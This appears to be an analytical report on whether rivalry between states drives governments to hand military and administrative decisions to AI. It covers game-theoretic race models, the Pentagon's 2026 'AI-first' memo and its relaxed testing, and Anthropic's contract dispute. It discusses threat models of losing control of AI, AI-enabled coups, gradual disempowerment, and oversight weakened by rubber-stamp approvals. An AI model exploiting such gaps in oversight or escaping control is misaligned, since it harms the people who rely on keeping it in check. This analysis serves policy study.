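# How competition between states pushes governments to hand decisions to AI systems

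## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In April 2026 the US Department of Defense approved a new edition of the manual its forces follow when they choose targets in battle. A person currently initiates each action, but the manual anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text is unpublished, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the reason it gives: the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

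States compete for economic growth and military strength, and AI could increase both. According to one argument, this competition pushes governments to seek AI investment, loosen the rules on AI and let AI systems make decisions that civilian officials and military officers used to make, even where each government would rather keep people in charge. Delegation here means letting an AI system make a decision, or letting it influence the decision so strongly that the person who approves it rarely changes it.

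### A chain of four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. States want an advantage over their rivals.
2. AI promises economic growth and military strength.
3. As machines become faster and cheaper, human judgment becomes the slow or costly step.
4. A state that keeps the human step expects to fall behind a state that drops it.

States want a relative advantage, which means being stronger or richer than a rival rather than better off than before. For example, a government might refuse a trade deal that would add two percent to its country's income and four percent to its rival's, because the rival could spend the difference on weapons. Realist scholars, who start from the fact that no higher authority protects states, expect such refusals. The Open University course text *China and the USA* quotes one of them, Joseph Grieco, on states being "acutely sensitive to any erosion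 of their relative capabilities". Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that such worries obstruct cooperation between two states, but argues that the wider implications differ from those that scholars usually draw.

A state often cannot make itself safer without making its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the lines would cancel each other out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memo favored building. Jervis points out that it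 never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and that this omission biased the analysis.

Jervis describes two versions of the trap. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only together. Each prefers to cooperate and deserts only for fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, so players defect out of greed as well as fear. A government that would rather keep people in charge is in the hunters' position, and reliable knowledge that its rival also keeps people in charge should be enough to stop it delegating decisions to AI. A government that hopes to win by delegating alone would see the same knowledge as an opportunity.

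Jervis also holds that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state can wait and see if it can absorb a rival's first move, but not if a surprise attack could destroy it. By that reasoning, the pressure to delegate should be far stronger in missile defense than in a tax office.

The economic side of the argument concerns chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper that treats advanced AI as a national security problem, argues that a large collection of capable AI systems rivals a skilled workforce, which in effect turns capital into labor. A country's power would then depend on how good its systems are and how many chips it has to run them. This explains the interest in compute, the processing power (mostly from specialized chips) that trains and runs AI systems, and in data centers, the buildings that house the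 chips. Governments that believe this forecast have reason to compete for data centers even if they never automate any of their own decisions.

The same paper describes how human judgment comes to look like a burden. Competitors outpace those who refuse to rely on AI to guide decisions, and authority shifts to machines through "small, apparently sensible decisions" that save time or money. Most of that passage concerns firms in a market. The military version takes up a few lines and rests on the assertion that a modern force without AI would lose to one that had it. This is a good reason to have AI, but the argument also requires that an army gain by removing the officer who approves each strike, which the assertion does not show.

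Other writers emphasize time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that leaders who feel threatened value speed and autonomy more, and so are readier to grant AI systems riskier permissions. Formal models of races give this reasoning more structure, as does the gradual disempowerment argument (people lose influence bit by bit as machines take over the work).

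### Degrees of delegation

Between a machine that advises and a machine that acts alone lie several arrangements. Take a tax office that handles refund claims and an air-defense crew that faces an incoming drone:

| Degree | Tax refund | Incoming drone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software flags a doubtful claim; a clerk examines it and decides | Software marks a radar track as probably hostile; an officer decides what to do |
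| Approval of each action (human in the loop) | Software prepares the payment; a clerk must release it | The system aims; it fires only when an officer approves |
| Right to stop the machine (human on the loop) | Software pays; a clerk can halt a payment | The system fires unless an officer cancels |
| No human part | Software pays or refuses, and no clerk sees the case | The system selects and fires, and nobody can call it off |

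Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI systems, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Published scales define their levels differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user still has an activity log and an emergency off switch at the highest of five levels. The highest level in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is called "human-out-of-the-loop". When an official calls a system "fully autonomous", we therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether anyone can still switch it off.

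"Approval" is just as ambiguous. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an approver is a user whom the system asks for approval only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that the user set beforehand. An agency could truthfully describe such a person as the one who approves, although the person never sees most of the decisions.

Officials' and vendors' assurances would place both civilian and military uses of AI high in the table. According to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026), the US tax agency uses AI from the software company Salesforce to process requests from the public, and a Salesforce executive said the software will not pay out funds or make final decisions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The first assurance comes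 from a vendor, and the second does not specify which decisions count as critical.

Even when a person has the formal right to approve an AI system's decisions, they may not check them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved design problem. Someone who has clicked yes several hundred times may stop reading what they approve. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy, describes behavioral research on this bias in military settings as limited. So there is little evidence for judging a defense ministry's promise that its officers will overrule the software when they should.

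By late 2026 governments can realistically delegate decisions to AI systems, which do much more than draft text. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without instruction at each one. ExecutiveGov describes agents at the US Food and Drug Administration that help with work ranging from meetings to the review of products before they go on sale. It also cites a survey, sponsored by ServiceNow, which sells such software, in which 15 percent of federal technology executives had agents in place and another 53 percent were exploring or testing them. The number of AI uses of all kinds that federal agencies reported rose from roughly 700 in 2023 to more than 3,600 by 2025, according to Wirtschafter's *Assessing the State of AI Adoption Across the Federal Government*, though agencies report unevenly. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, some of which identify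 targets automatically, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The results are mixed. In July a member of Congress complained that AI and automation at the Department of Veterans Affairs had produced wrong information and slowed work down.

### Other reasons to delegate

A government can hand decisions to machines for reasons that have little to do with a rival, the most obvious being to save money. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He attributed this to cuts to staff and contracts. He would still give agents minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person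 only if the agency has sound risk management and monitors its networks continuously. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted to keep humans in the loop, so tight budgets do not lead every official to the same view.

Control over citizens and officials is another possible motive. A ruler may want software to watch the population, or may prefer it to clerks and officers who can take bribes, leak or refuse an order. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says that AI might improve record keeping and reduce corruption. These are claims about what AI could do for a government, not evidence that a particular government adopted it for that purpose.

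Finally, AI companies may lobby for delegation because they sell the systems. Jervis saw an older form of this in the arms trade. Where a military-industrial complex (the armed forces and the firms that supply them) presses for weapons, even states content with the status quo find it harder to cooperate. In AI, the rivalry argument can also serve a commercial interest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and reject, a camp that opposes any government requirement on AI companies, including tests for weapons-related abilities, on the ground that rules would "allow China to win". A company that avoids a testing rule benefits whether or not that claim is true. But not all suppliers push for delegation in every case. Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon runs on its classified networks, fell out with the department because it insisted the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

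### Four questions for every case

Telling these motives apart takes the same questions each time:

1. Which decision moved from people to a machine, if any?
2. Which rival was invoked, and by whom?
3. What else could explain it?
4. What held it back?

The claim says "if any" because governments' plans go further than their current practice. The targeting manual describes future operations, and the Pentagon says its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". By that account, no decision to strike has been handed to AI. But the Pentagon has also announced a network of AI agents to bring commanders information faster. A commander who sees only the targets that software has ranked near the top has given up part of the choice, even if a human still signs the order.

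To support the claim, a speaker must use the rival as a reason to delegate, not just mention it. Rojas mentioned China and Russia, but as hostile states against which the country should protect itself by regulating AI. The targeting manual cites unnamed adversaries as a reason for autonomy. The Pentagon does not release the manual to the public, which is modest evidence that its drafters meant what they wrote, since they were not trying to win over voters. They may still have wanted to persuade whoever sets their budget. The 1903 railway memo suggests also checking whether the officials who invoked the rival ever considered that both sides might hold back.

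Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern. If money is the cause, delegation should follow budget cuts and start with routine, high-volume work. If the cause is a government's desire for control, delegation should start with policing and the supervision of its own staff, with or without a foreign rival. If lobbying is the cause, policy should track what suppliers ask for. If rivalry is the cause, delegation should appear in tasks where acting faster than an opponent matters, and the pressure to delegate should ease when the opponent credibly holds back.

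Sometimes the desire to save money cannot be separated from competition as a cause. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission of a planned US headquarters for drones and robotics, which includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning destroying an enemy's expensive equipment with cheap machines. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) presents this ability as the growing source of advantage between great powers. In this case, saving money is a way of beating the rival, so counting it as a separate explanation would be a mistake.

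The claim is that competition forces governments to delegate decisions to AI, so testing it means looking at what has held delegation back. If governments have no choice, restraints should give way once a rival appears. A restraint that survives counts against the claim, so its strength needs checking too. The Pentagon, which announced in January 2026 that it intended to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", has had six principles for responsible AI since 2021. KJZZ reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building military AI tools. Most of their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four of the ten officials said that the requirements for their projects did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the tools continuously after deployment.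 The principles are set out in a memo and are not binding. The office that helps to teach them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

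## Why rivalry could force delegation, and why it might not

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to criticize theories in which technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, defended part of the idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He proposed a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. People can use a new technology in many ways, but competition between countries for wealth and military strength limits which technologies and institutions last.

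Dafoe put it more simply in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. He recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology opens a door but forces nobody to walk through it. He answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

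The same reasoning applies to ways of governing. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other kinds of political organization. They made economic life more uniform, including weights and measures, and were better able to wage war. Letting software make a ministry's decisions is another way of organizing a state, so by Dafoe's reasoning it would spread if it made states richer or stronger, whatever officials thought of it.

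Dafoe limits the claim by allowing that constructivists, who hold that people's interests and beliefs shape technology, can also be right. He thinks this depends above all on the scale at which one looks. In one ministry over one year, the outcome can depend on disputes among officials, a budget shortfall or a minister's change of mind. Across many states and a century, it should be hard to find a great power that went without a weapon its rivals found decisive. So the theory does not predict that a given government will delegate a given decision by 2026. This also makes it hard to refute, because a government that has kept people in charge for three years may be a real exception or may not have suffered for it yet.

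Competition does not always make states reform. In the nineteenth century, China and Japan both faced a growing threat from Western powers. According to Koyama (2018), Japan responded by building up and modernizing its state, while China made a more limited attempt that failed and left its central government weaker. Nearly a century of political turmoil followed in China. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin 2025) compares these outcomes with the neorealist expectation that threatened states build up their strength, which requires an efficient bureaucracy. China suffered badly for falling behind, as Dafoe would expect, but the threat alone did not make its government reform. The claim that rivalry forces states to delegate is weaker if it means only that they suffer later for choosing not to.

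A state that falls behind today also risks less than it once did, at least in territory. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016), a conference paper, reports that norms of territorial integrity consolidated after 1945. It also reports that in this period, democracies with strong allies first responded to military pressure by lowering taxes and moving spending toward social programs, and raised taxes only in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes quickly but failed to build lasting fiscal institutions. Since military pressure did not push even tax rates in one direction, there is little reason to expect it to push every government to delegate decisions to AI to the same degree.

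### What governments need their people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Machines would take over one task after another because they do it better or more cheaply, and those who refused to replace people would eventually lose out to those who replaced them.

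Governments respond to citizens partly because of elections, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that governments need people to pay taxes, work in the economy and the administration, and serve as soldiers. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even collecting taxes depends on most people complying without being forced.

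Dictators, too, need people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse an order, join a coup or stand aside while a crowd storms the palace. Officials in ordinary administration also soften the law by applying it with some discretion.

AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce much of a country's output, they also generate much of its tax revenue, and the government depends less on having healthy, educated and productive citizens. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would let it keep order while relying on fewer people who might refuse to obey. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, which might become so complex that citizens could not deal with them without help.

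Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for governments to hand decisions to AI systems. The first is geopolitical competition, because countries that rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation might fall behind those willing to give AI more power. The second is administrative efficiency, because software runs around the clock. The third is control, because AI systems that obey the government do not build power bases of their own.

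Only one of these incentives involves a rival. The other two could cause citizens to lose their influence even in a country without foreign enemies. So evidence that people are losing influence over their governments does not show that rivalry is the cause.

A state that delegates decisions to AI could still look democratic. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians formally decide, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Oversight boards still meet, but the systems they oversee are too complex for them to check without more AI. This delegation would be hard to notice because no law would have to formally transfer power to AI.

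*Gradual Disempowerment* supports this argument with historical analogies and reasoning about incentives. It does not measure how far the process has gone, and it lists developing such measures as future work. The weakest step is the inference that governments will serve people less because they need them less. Pensioners pay little tax and do not fight, yet governments in many democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the power of the vote is easier to weaken once a government can do without voters' taxes and military service. That is plausible, but they do not show how long voting rights would remain effective without that dependence.

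### How attracting AI investment could cost citizens influence

Much of this argument relies on a comparison with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend little on taxing their citizens. When citizens pay little or no tax, they take less part in politics. The government can also hand out money to keep the loyalty of the groups it most needs, such as the army and leading families. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that income from AI could work like income from oil.

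Competition for AI investment can reduce human influence even if the government that wins the investment never automates one of its own decisions. The government tries to attract AI companies because it expects growth, and perhaps an advantage over a rival. As AI systems take over work, income moves from workers to whoever owns the systems. Labor now receives around 60 percent of US GDP, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century, so a lot of income could move. The tax base moves with it, and the government comes to depend on AI companies for money that used to come from its citizens.

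Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from workers and 20 from AI companies. A policy that puts a quarter of the workforce out of work would cost it 20 units, while one that drives away a quarter of the AI companies would cost it 5. If the shares were reversed, the losses would be 5 and 20 units respectively. A finance minister would then have four times as much reason to worry about the companies as about the workers, even though the constitution and voting rights hadn't changed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the companies to use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion directly.

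Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay citizens an income would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them, so it would gain economic leverage over them just as they lost theirs.

The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so resource income does not undo strong institutions by itself. Oil also stays in the ground, while a company can build its next data center elsewhere, so a government dependent on AI income would be more anxious to please companies than an oil state has to be. The mechanism also works only if the state collects the revenue. A state that wins a data center by waiving most of the taxes on it gives up revenue without becoming a rentier. Finally, the shift in revenue requires AI to replace labor on a large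 scale, and a data center that mostly serves customers abroad does not do that in its host country.

### When delegation is the best reply

Dafoe and Kulveit both rely on the idea that a state that holds back will lose to one that does not. A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when that is true.

In a simple model, two rival states each decide whether to keep human review of a military decision or delegate it to a machine. If both keep review, each gets 5. If one delegates alone, it acts faster and gets 7, while its rival gets 1. If both delegate, the advantages cancel out and each gets 5, much like Britain and Russia with their two railways to Seistan. But machines also cause accidents, for example by mistaking a passenger plane for a bomber and starting a fight that neither government wanted. Each state that delegates therefore lowers both states' expected payoffs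 by c, so if both delegate, each loses 2c.

| Accident loss c | If the rival keeps review | If the rival delegates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping brings 5, delegating 6 | Keeping brings 0, delegating 3 | Both delegate; each gets 3 |
| 3 | Keeping brings 5, delegating 4 | Keeping brings −2, delegating −1 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 5 | Keeping brings 5, delegating 2 | Keeping brings −4, delegating −5 | Both keep review; each gets 5 |

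When c is 1, delegation is the best reply to anything the rival does. Both states delegate and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had kept review. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in this case competition does force governments to delegate. When c is 3, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each state keeps review if it thinks the other will and delegates if it does not. With these payoffs, a government will keep review only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. When c is 5, each state keeps review even if the other delegates, so rivalry does not force delegation.

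Delegation is always worthwhile below 2 and never worthwhile above 4. In between, whether it is worthwhile depends on trust. These thresholds would be the same if each state's accidents hurt only itself, because a self-interested state ignores the harm it does to its rival, but the damage would be smaller.

No government knows c, so each acts on its own estimate, and one government's mistake can lead both to delegate. Suppose the true value is 3, but officials in one state have read optimistic test reports and believe it is 1. They delegate. Officials in the other state know the true value and would have kept review if their rival had. Now they would get −2 by keeping review and −1 by delegating, so they delegate too. Both states end up at −1 instead of 5.

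By the same logic, a state can gain by convincing its rival that the machines are dangerous. If the true value of c is 5 and both sides know it, both keep review without a treaty. A state would then benefit from publishing the results of failed tests, although a suspicious rival might take them for a trick.

The example leaves out that real governments can delegate by degrees and that they face the same rival repeatedly. It also assumes a large reward for delegating alone, which fits air defense better than tax administration. If that reward is close to zero, even small errors make human review the better choice, and a tax office that delegates anyway probably has another reason.

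### Cutting corners to finish first

Developers face a similar choice about how much care to take while building an AI system. The best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it to support the claim that competition between companies or states could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

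Another example, with invented numbers that are not those of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, can show why this might happen. Two equally skilled developers are racing. A careful developer runs a 5 percent risk of a disaster that ruins both, and a hasty one runs a 25 percent risk. If they take equal care, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a hasty developer always beats a careful one. Finishing first without a disaster is worth 10, and a disaster is worth 0.

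Even if the technology stays the same, each developer's choice then depends on how much it would mind losing. If a developer places no value on a safe victory by the other side, it averages 4.75 (95 percent of 5) when both are careful and 7.5 when it alone rushes, so it cuts corners. If it values the other side's safe victory at 8, it averages 8.55 when both are careful and still only 7.5 when it alone rushes, so it stays careful as long as it trusts the other to do so.

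Governments that describe a rival's success as intolerable therefore raise the risk they are willing to take. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The article also notes that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race comes from the technology industry, and compares it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

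### The case against racing

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for racing to the next stage, superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all such work. They accept two assumptions made by those who favor a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. From these assumptions they conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous.

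The first danger of racing to build superintelligence is war. The winner's advantage is decisive only if it defeats a rival's nuclear deterrent, and a rival that sees this coming has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid that risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be no reason to race against them. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it uses so much energy and so many chips and researchers. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. If spies can steal the research, the leader has no lasting lead, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to use force.

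A state could also lose control of the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that a system able to defeat every army would threaten the survival of the state that built it. They also argue that a decisive lead could come only from a very fast jump in ability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

The last danger they describe is the closest to those in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Whoever controls such a system inside the winning country, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else at home. That would make a coup far easier, so a country that joined the race to protect its democracy could lose it.

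Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table makes sense only if the column player's payoff is listed first, the reverse of the usual order.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even a one-in-eight chance that its rival will too. But this result depends on the numbers they picked. By giving a state that races alone 2 rather than something closer to 10, they assume that winning a race is nearly as bad as losing it. Someone who thinks the winner would do well would choose different numbers.

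Another of their examples shows how a rational state could still race. In this example, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally terrible, so it builds. Inspections could change its mind by bringing the 20 percent below 10. Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections would work, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary uses of AI and would not be integrated into the economy. In their view, agreements have historically been verifiable under those conditions.

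Delegation inside governments meets neither condition. The same program may advise an officer or replace him depending on one setting, and an inspector who counts chips would not see the difference. AI is also part of everyday administration in tax offices, hospitals and supply depots. The argument that states can escape a race to superintelligence is therefore weaker when applied to competitive delegation. A government can want to keep people in charge and prefer that its rival do the same, but have no way to find out whether the rival does.

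*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, reaches a similar conclusion, but its argument depends less on a single decisive breakthrough. Its three risks are that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that everyone could lose control of AI systems. The paper adds that war might start by mistake, because AI is harder for inspectors to count than planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same technology and each conclude that it would win.

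In the two-state example, the outcome depended on what governments believed. If tests are often misleading, officials can misjudge both the reward for delegating alone and the size of c. They may also disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

The article says that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public, but might start if Washington insists that a race is under way. It also points out that rivals can help each other without trust. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have hurt Americans too. A state that finds a way to make AI safer has the same reason to share it with rivals. In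 the two-state example, sharing it lowers c, which reduces the damage but can also make delegation worthwhile, as happens when c falls from 5 to 1.

### Being first or adopting widely

All of this assumes that being first matters a great deal. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that for technologies with many uses, such as electricity, national power comes from how widely a country adopts them. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Engines of Power* (2023), which Ding wrote with Dafoe, to explain the limits of the argument for racing. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, countries behind the technological forefront can still adopt and develop it themselves, remain competitive and keep up militarily.

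Practical obstacles could slow the spread of AI systems. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the skeptics cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. An army with a new system in the laboratory still has to buy it, train people on it and rewrite its procedures.

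If Ding is right, a government that fears falling behind can let a rival delegate first, watch what goes wrong and copy what works. In Jervis's terms, it can absorb the rival's first move, which is when the security dilemma is mildest. It also has much less reason to race to build the most capable system.

But the pressure may only shift to other institutions. If a country's power depends on how widely it uses AI, every ministry, factory and regiment that doesn't use it is a national weakness, and the government has a reason to set adoption targets for all of them. Ding's argument could be used to justify rushing AI into welfare offices, which nobody would have considered part of a race to superintelligence.

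A country can use AI widely without delegating decisions to it. If every clerk has an AI assistant but still makes the final decision, the country has adopted AI as widely as one that has replaced its clerks with AI. Ding's argument gives a reason to replace the clerks only if doing so adds something that equipping them with AI does not, such as speed or a large saving. Adoption figures alone cannot show this, because they count users and don't record who makes the decisions.

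### Do unreliable machines lose wars?

Competition could also work against delegation. An army that hands its decisions to unreliable machines may hit the wrong targets, fall for tricks and lose. On this view, careless delegation puts a state at a disadvantage just as outdated technology does, so officers who want to win have good reason to leave people in charge of the decisions they make better than machines.

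Some evidence from military history supports this. The Dupuy Institute, which continues the work of the historian Trevor Dupuy, applies his findings to robotics and AI. It thinks human ingenuity is more likely to offset deadlier weapons than the weapons are to bring quick victories. Dupuy believed that armies since the mid-nineteenth century had needed suitable leadership and close coordination between the economy, science and the military to benefit from a new technology.

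*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists weaknesses in AI systems that an enemy could exploit. A system may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and it may carry over the biases of the state that designed it. Opponents can also manipulate even the most advanced systems with carefully chosen inputs, which matters more in war than in an office because an enemy is always looking for ways to do it.

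Suppose that in the two-state example there are no accidents, but the machine may fail in battle. If it works, a state that delegates alone gets 7. If it fails, the rival gains the advantage and the delegating state gets 1. Keeping human review would bring 5, so delegating is better on average only if the machine works more than two times in three. If it is less reliable than that, a government that wants to win will keep its officers reviewing decisions.

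The best reply to this objection is that AI systems become more reliable. The objection supports keeping people involved only while their judgment adds something in battle. After that, competition would favor states that delegate carefully over those that delegate carelessly, and both over those that do not delegate. If the objection holds, we should see delays and testing, but not permanent limits.

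A state that delegates carelessly can also go a long time without being defeated, because major wars are rare. Between wars, officials have to judge their systems by exercises and test reports, which reveal speed more easily than rare failures, so a careless choice can look like a success for years. Some failures also harm both sides. If one side's AI system starts a nuclear war by mistake, the other side does not gain from having kept human officers in control.

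The objection is therefore stronger where mistakes show quickly. A drone unit that fights every day learns within weeks whether its software picks the right targets, and its commanders can take decisions back if it doesn't. The crew of a nuclear early-warning center may never see its system face a real attack, so they may never learn whether it would detect one.

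## The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) His six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), went to the department's senior leaders and commanders. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race and sets deadlines and reporting duties that make officials act as if they were in one. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists two companion memos from the same day and a speech three days later.

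### From rivalry to procedure

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly each priority project puts software into use. The Deputy Secretary receives the figures every month. The office must also arrange for suppliers' newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a "primary procurement criterion" for future models.

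Other orders in the Department of War memo concern officials who might slow things down. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring and "test and evaluation and certification". He seems to count testing rules among the blockers, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he could also mean obstacles that hold up testing.

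Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help their missions. The department's cost-assessment director will review the funding of any military exercise that leaves out AI and autonomy or includes them only for show.

If a test officer takes 60 days to examine a new model, she misses the 30-day target and her delay can show up in the monthly figures. The board can also waive her test if no statute requires it. If she approves the model after 20 days, she meets the target. The model may fail a year later, but Hegseth orders no monthly count of failures. An official who cares about her career therefore has a reason to hurry, even if she never thinks about a foreign rival.

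Hegseth also tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system pursues the goals its designers intended. If he means this, he is telling the forces to use systems that may misbehave. But elsewhere in the memo "aligned" means consistent with policy, so he may instead mean that offices have not yet agreed on a plan. He doesn't estimate either risk. In terms of the earlier two-state example, he assumes that the accident loss c is small compared with the loss from falling behind.

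### Projects that affect decisions and projects that do not

The Department of War memo starts seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and gives each of them six months to produce a first demonstration.

| Project | What it should do | Connection to military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | Build AI agents for battle management and decision support | Direct |
| Swarm Forge | Let elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Indirect, through tactics and weapons |
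| Ender's Foundry | Speed up simulations | Indirect, through planning and training |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Indirect, through weapons development |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Unclear from the description |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million staff | Mostly office work |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop agents for administrative work | Mostly office work |

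Agent Network matters most for delegation. It covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and Hegseth doesn't say which of them a person must approve. "Decision support" suggests that officers would still decide, but "execution" could include software that carries out part of a strike.

Office tools can influence decisions too. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who refuses to see staff about any product they have not run through AI at least once. If that product is a paper setting out a commander's options, the software may have influenced which options the commander sees. But the commander can read the paper slowly and reject it, which is harder to do with a recommendation during an attack.

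### The dispute with Anthropic

In the same memo, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. Under such terms, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic was already resisting these terms.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms under which the military used Claude had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions so that Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing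 surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible.

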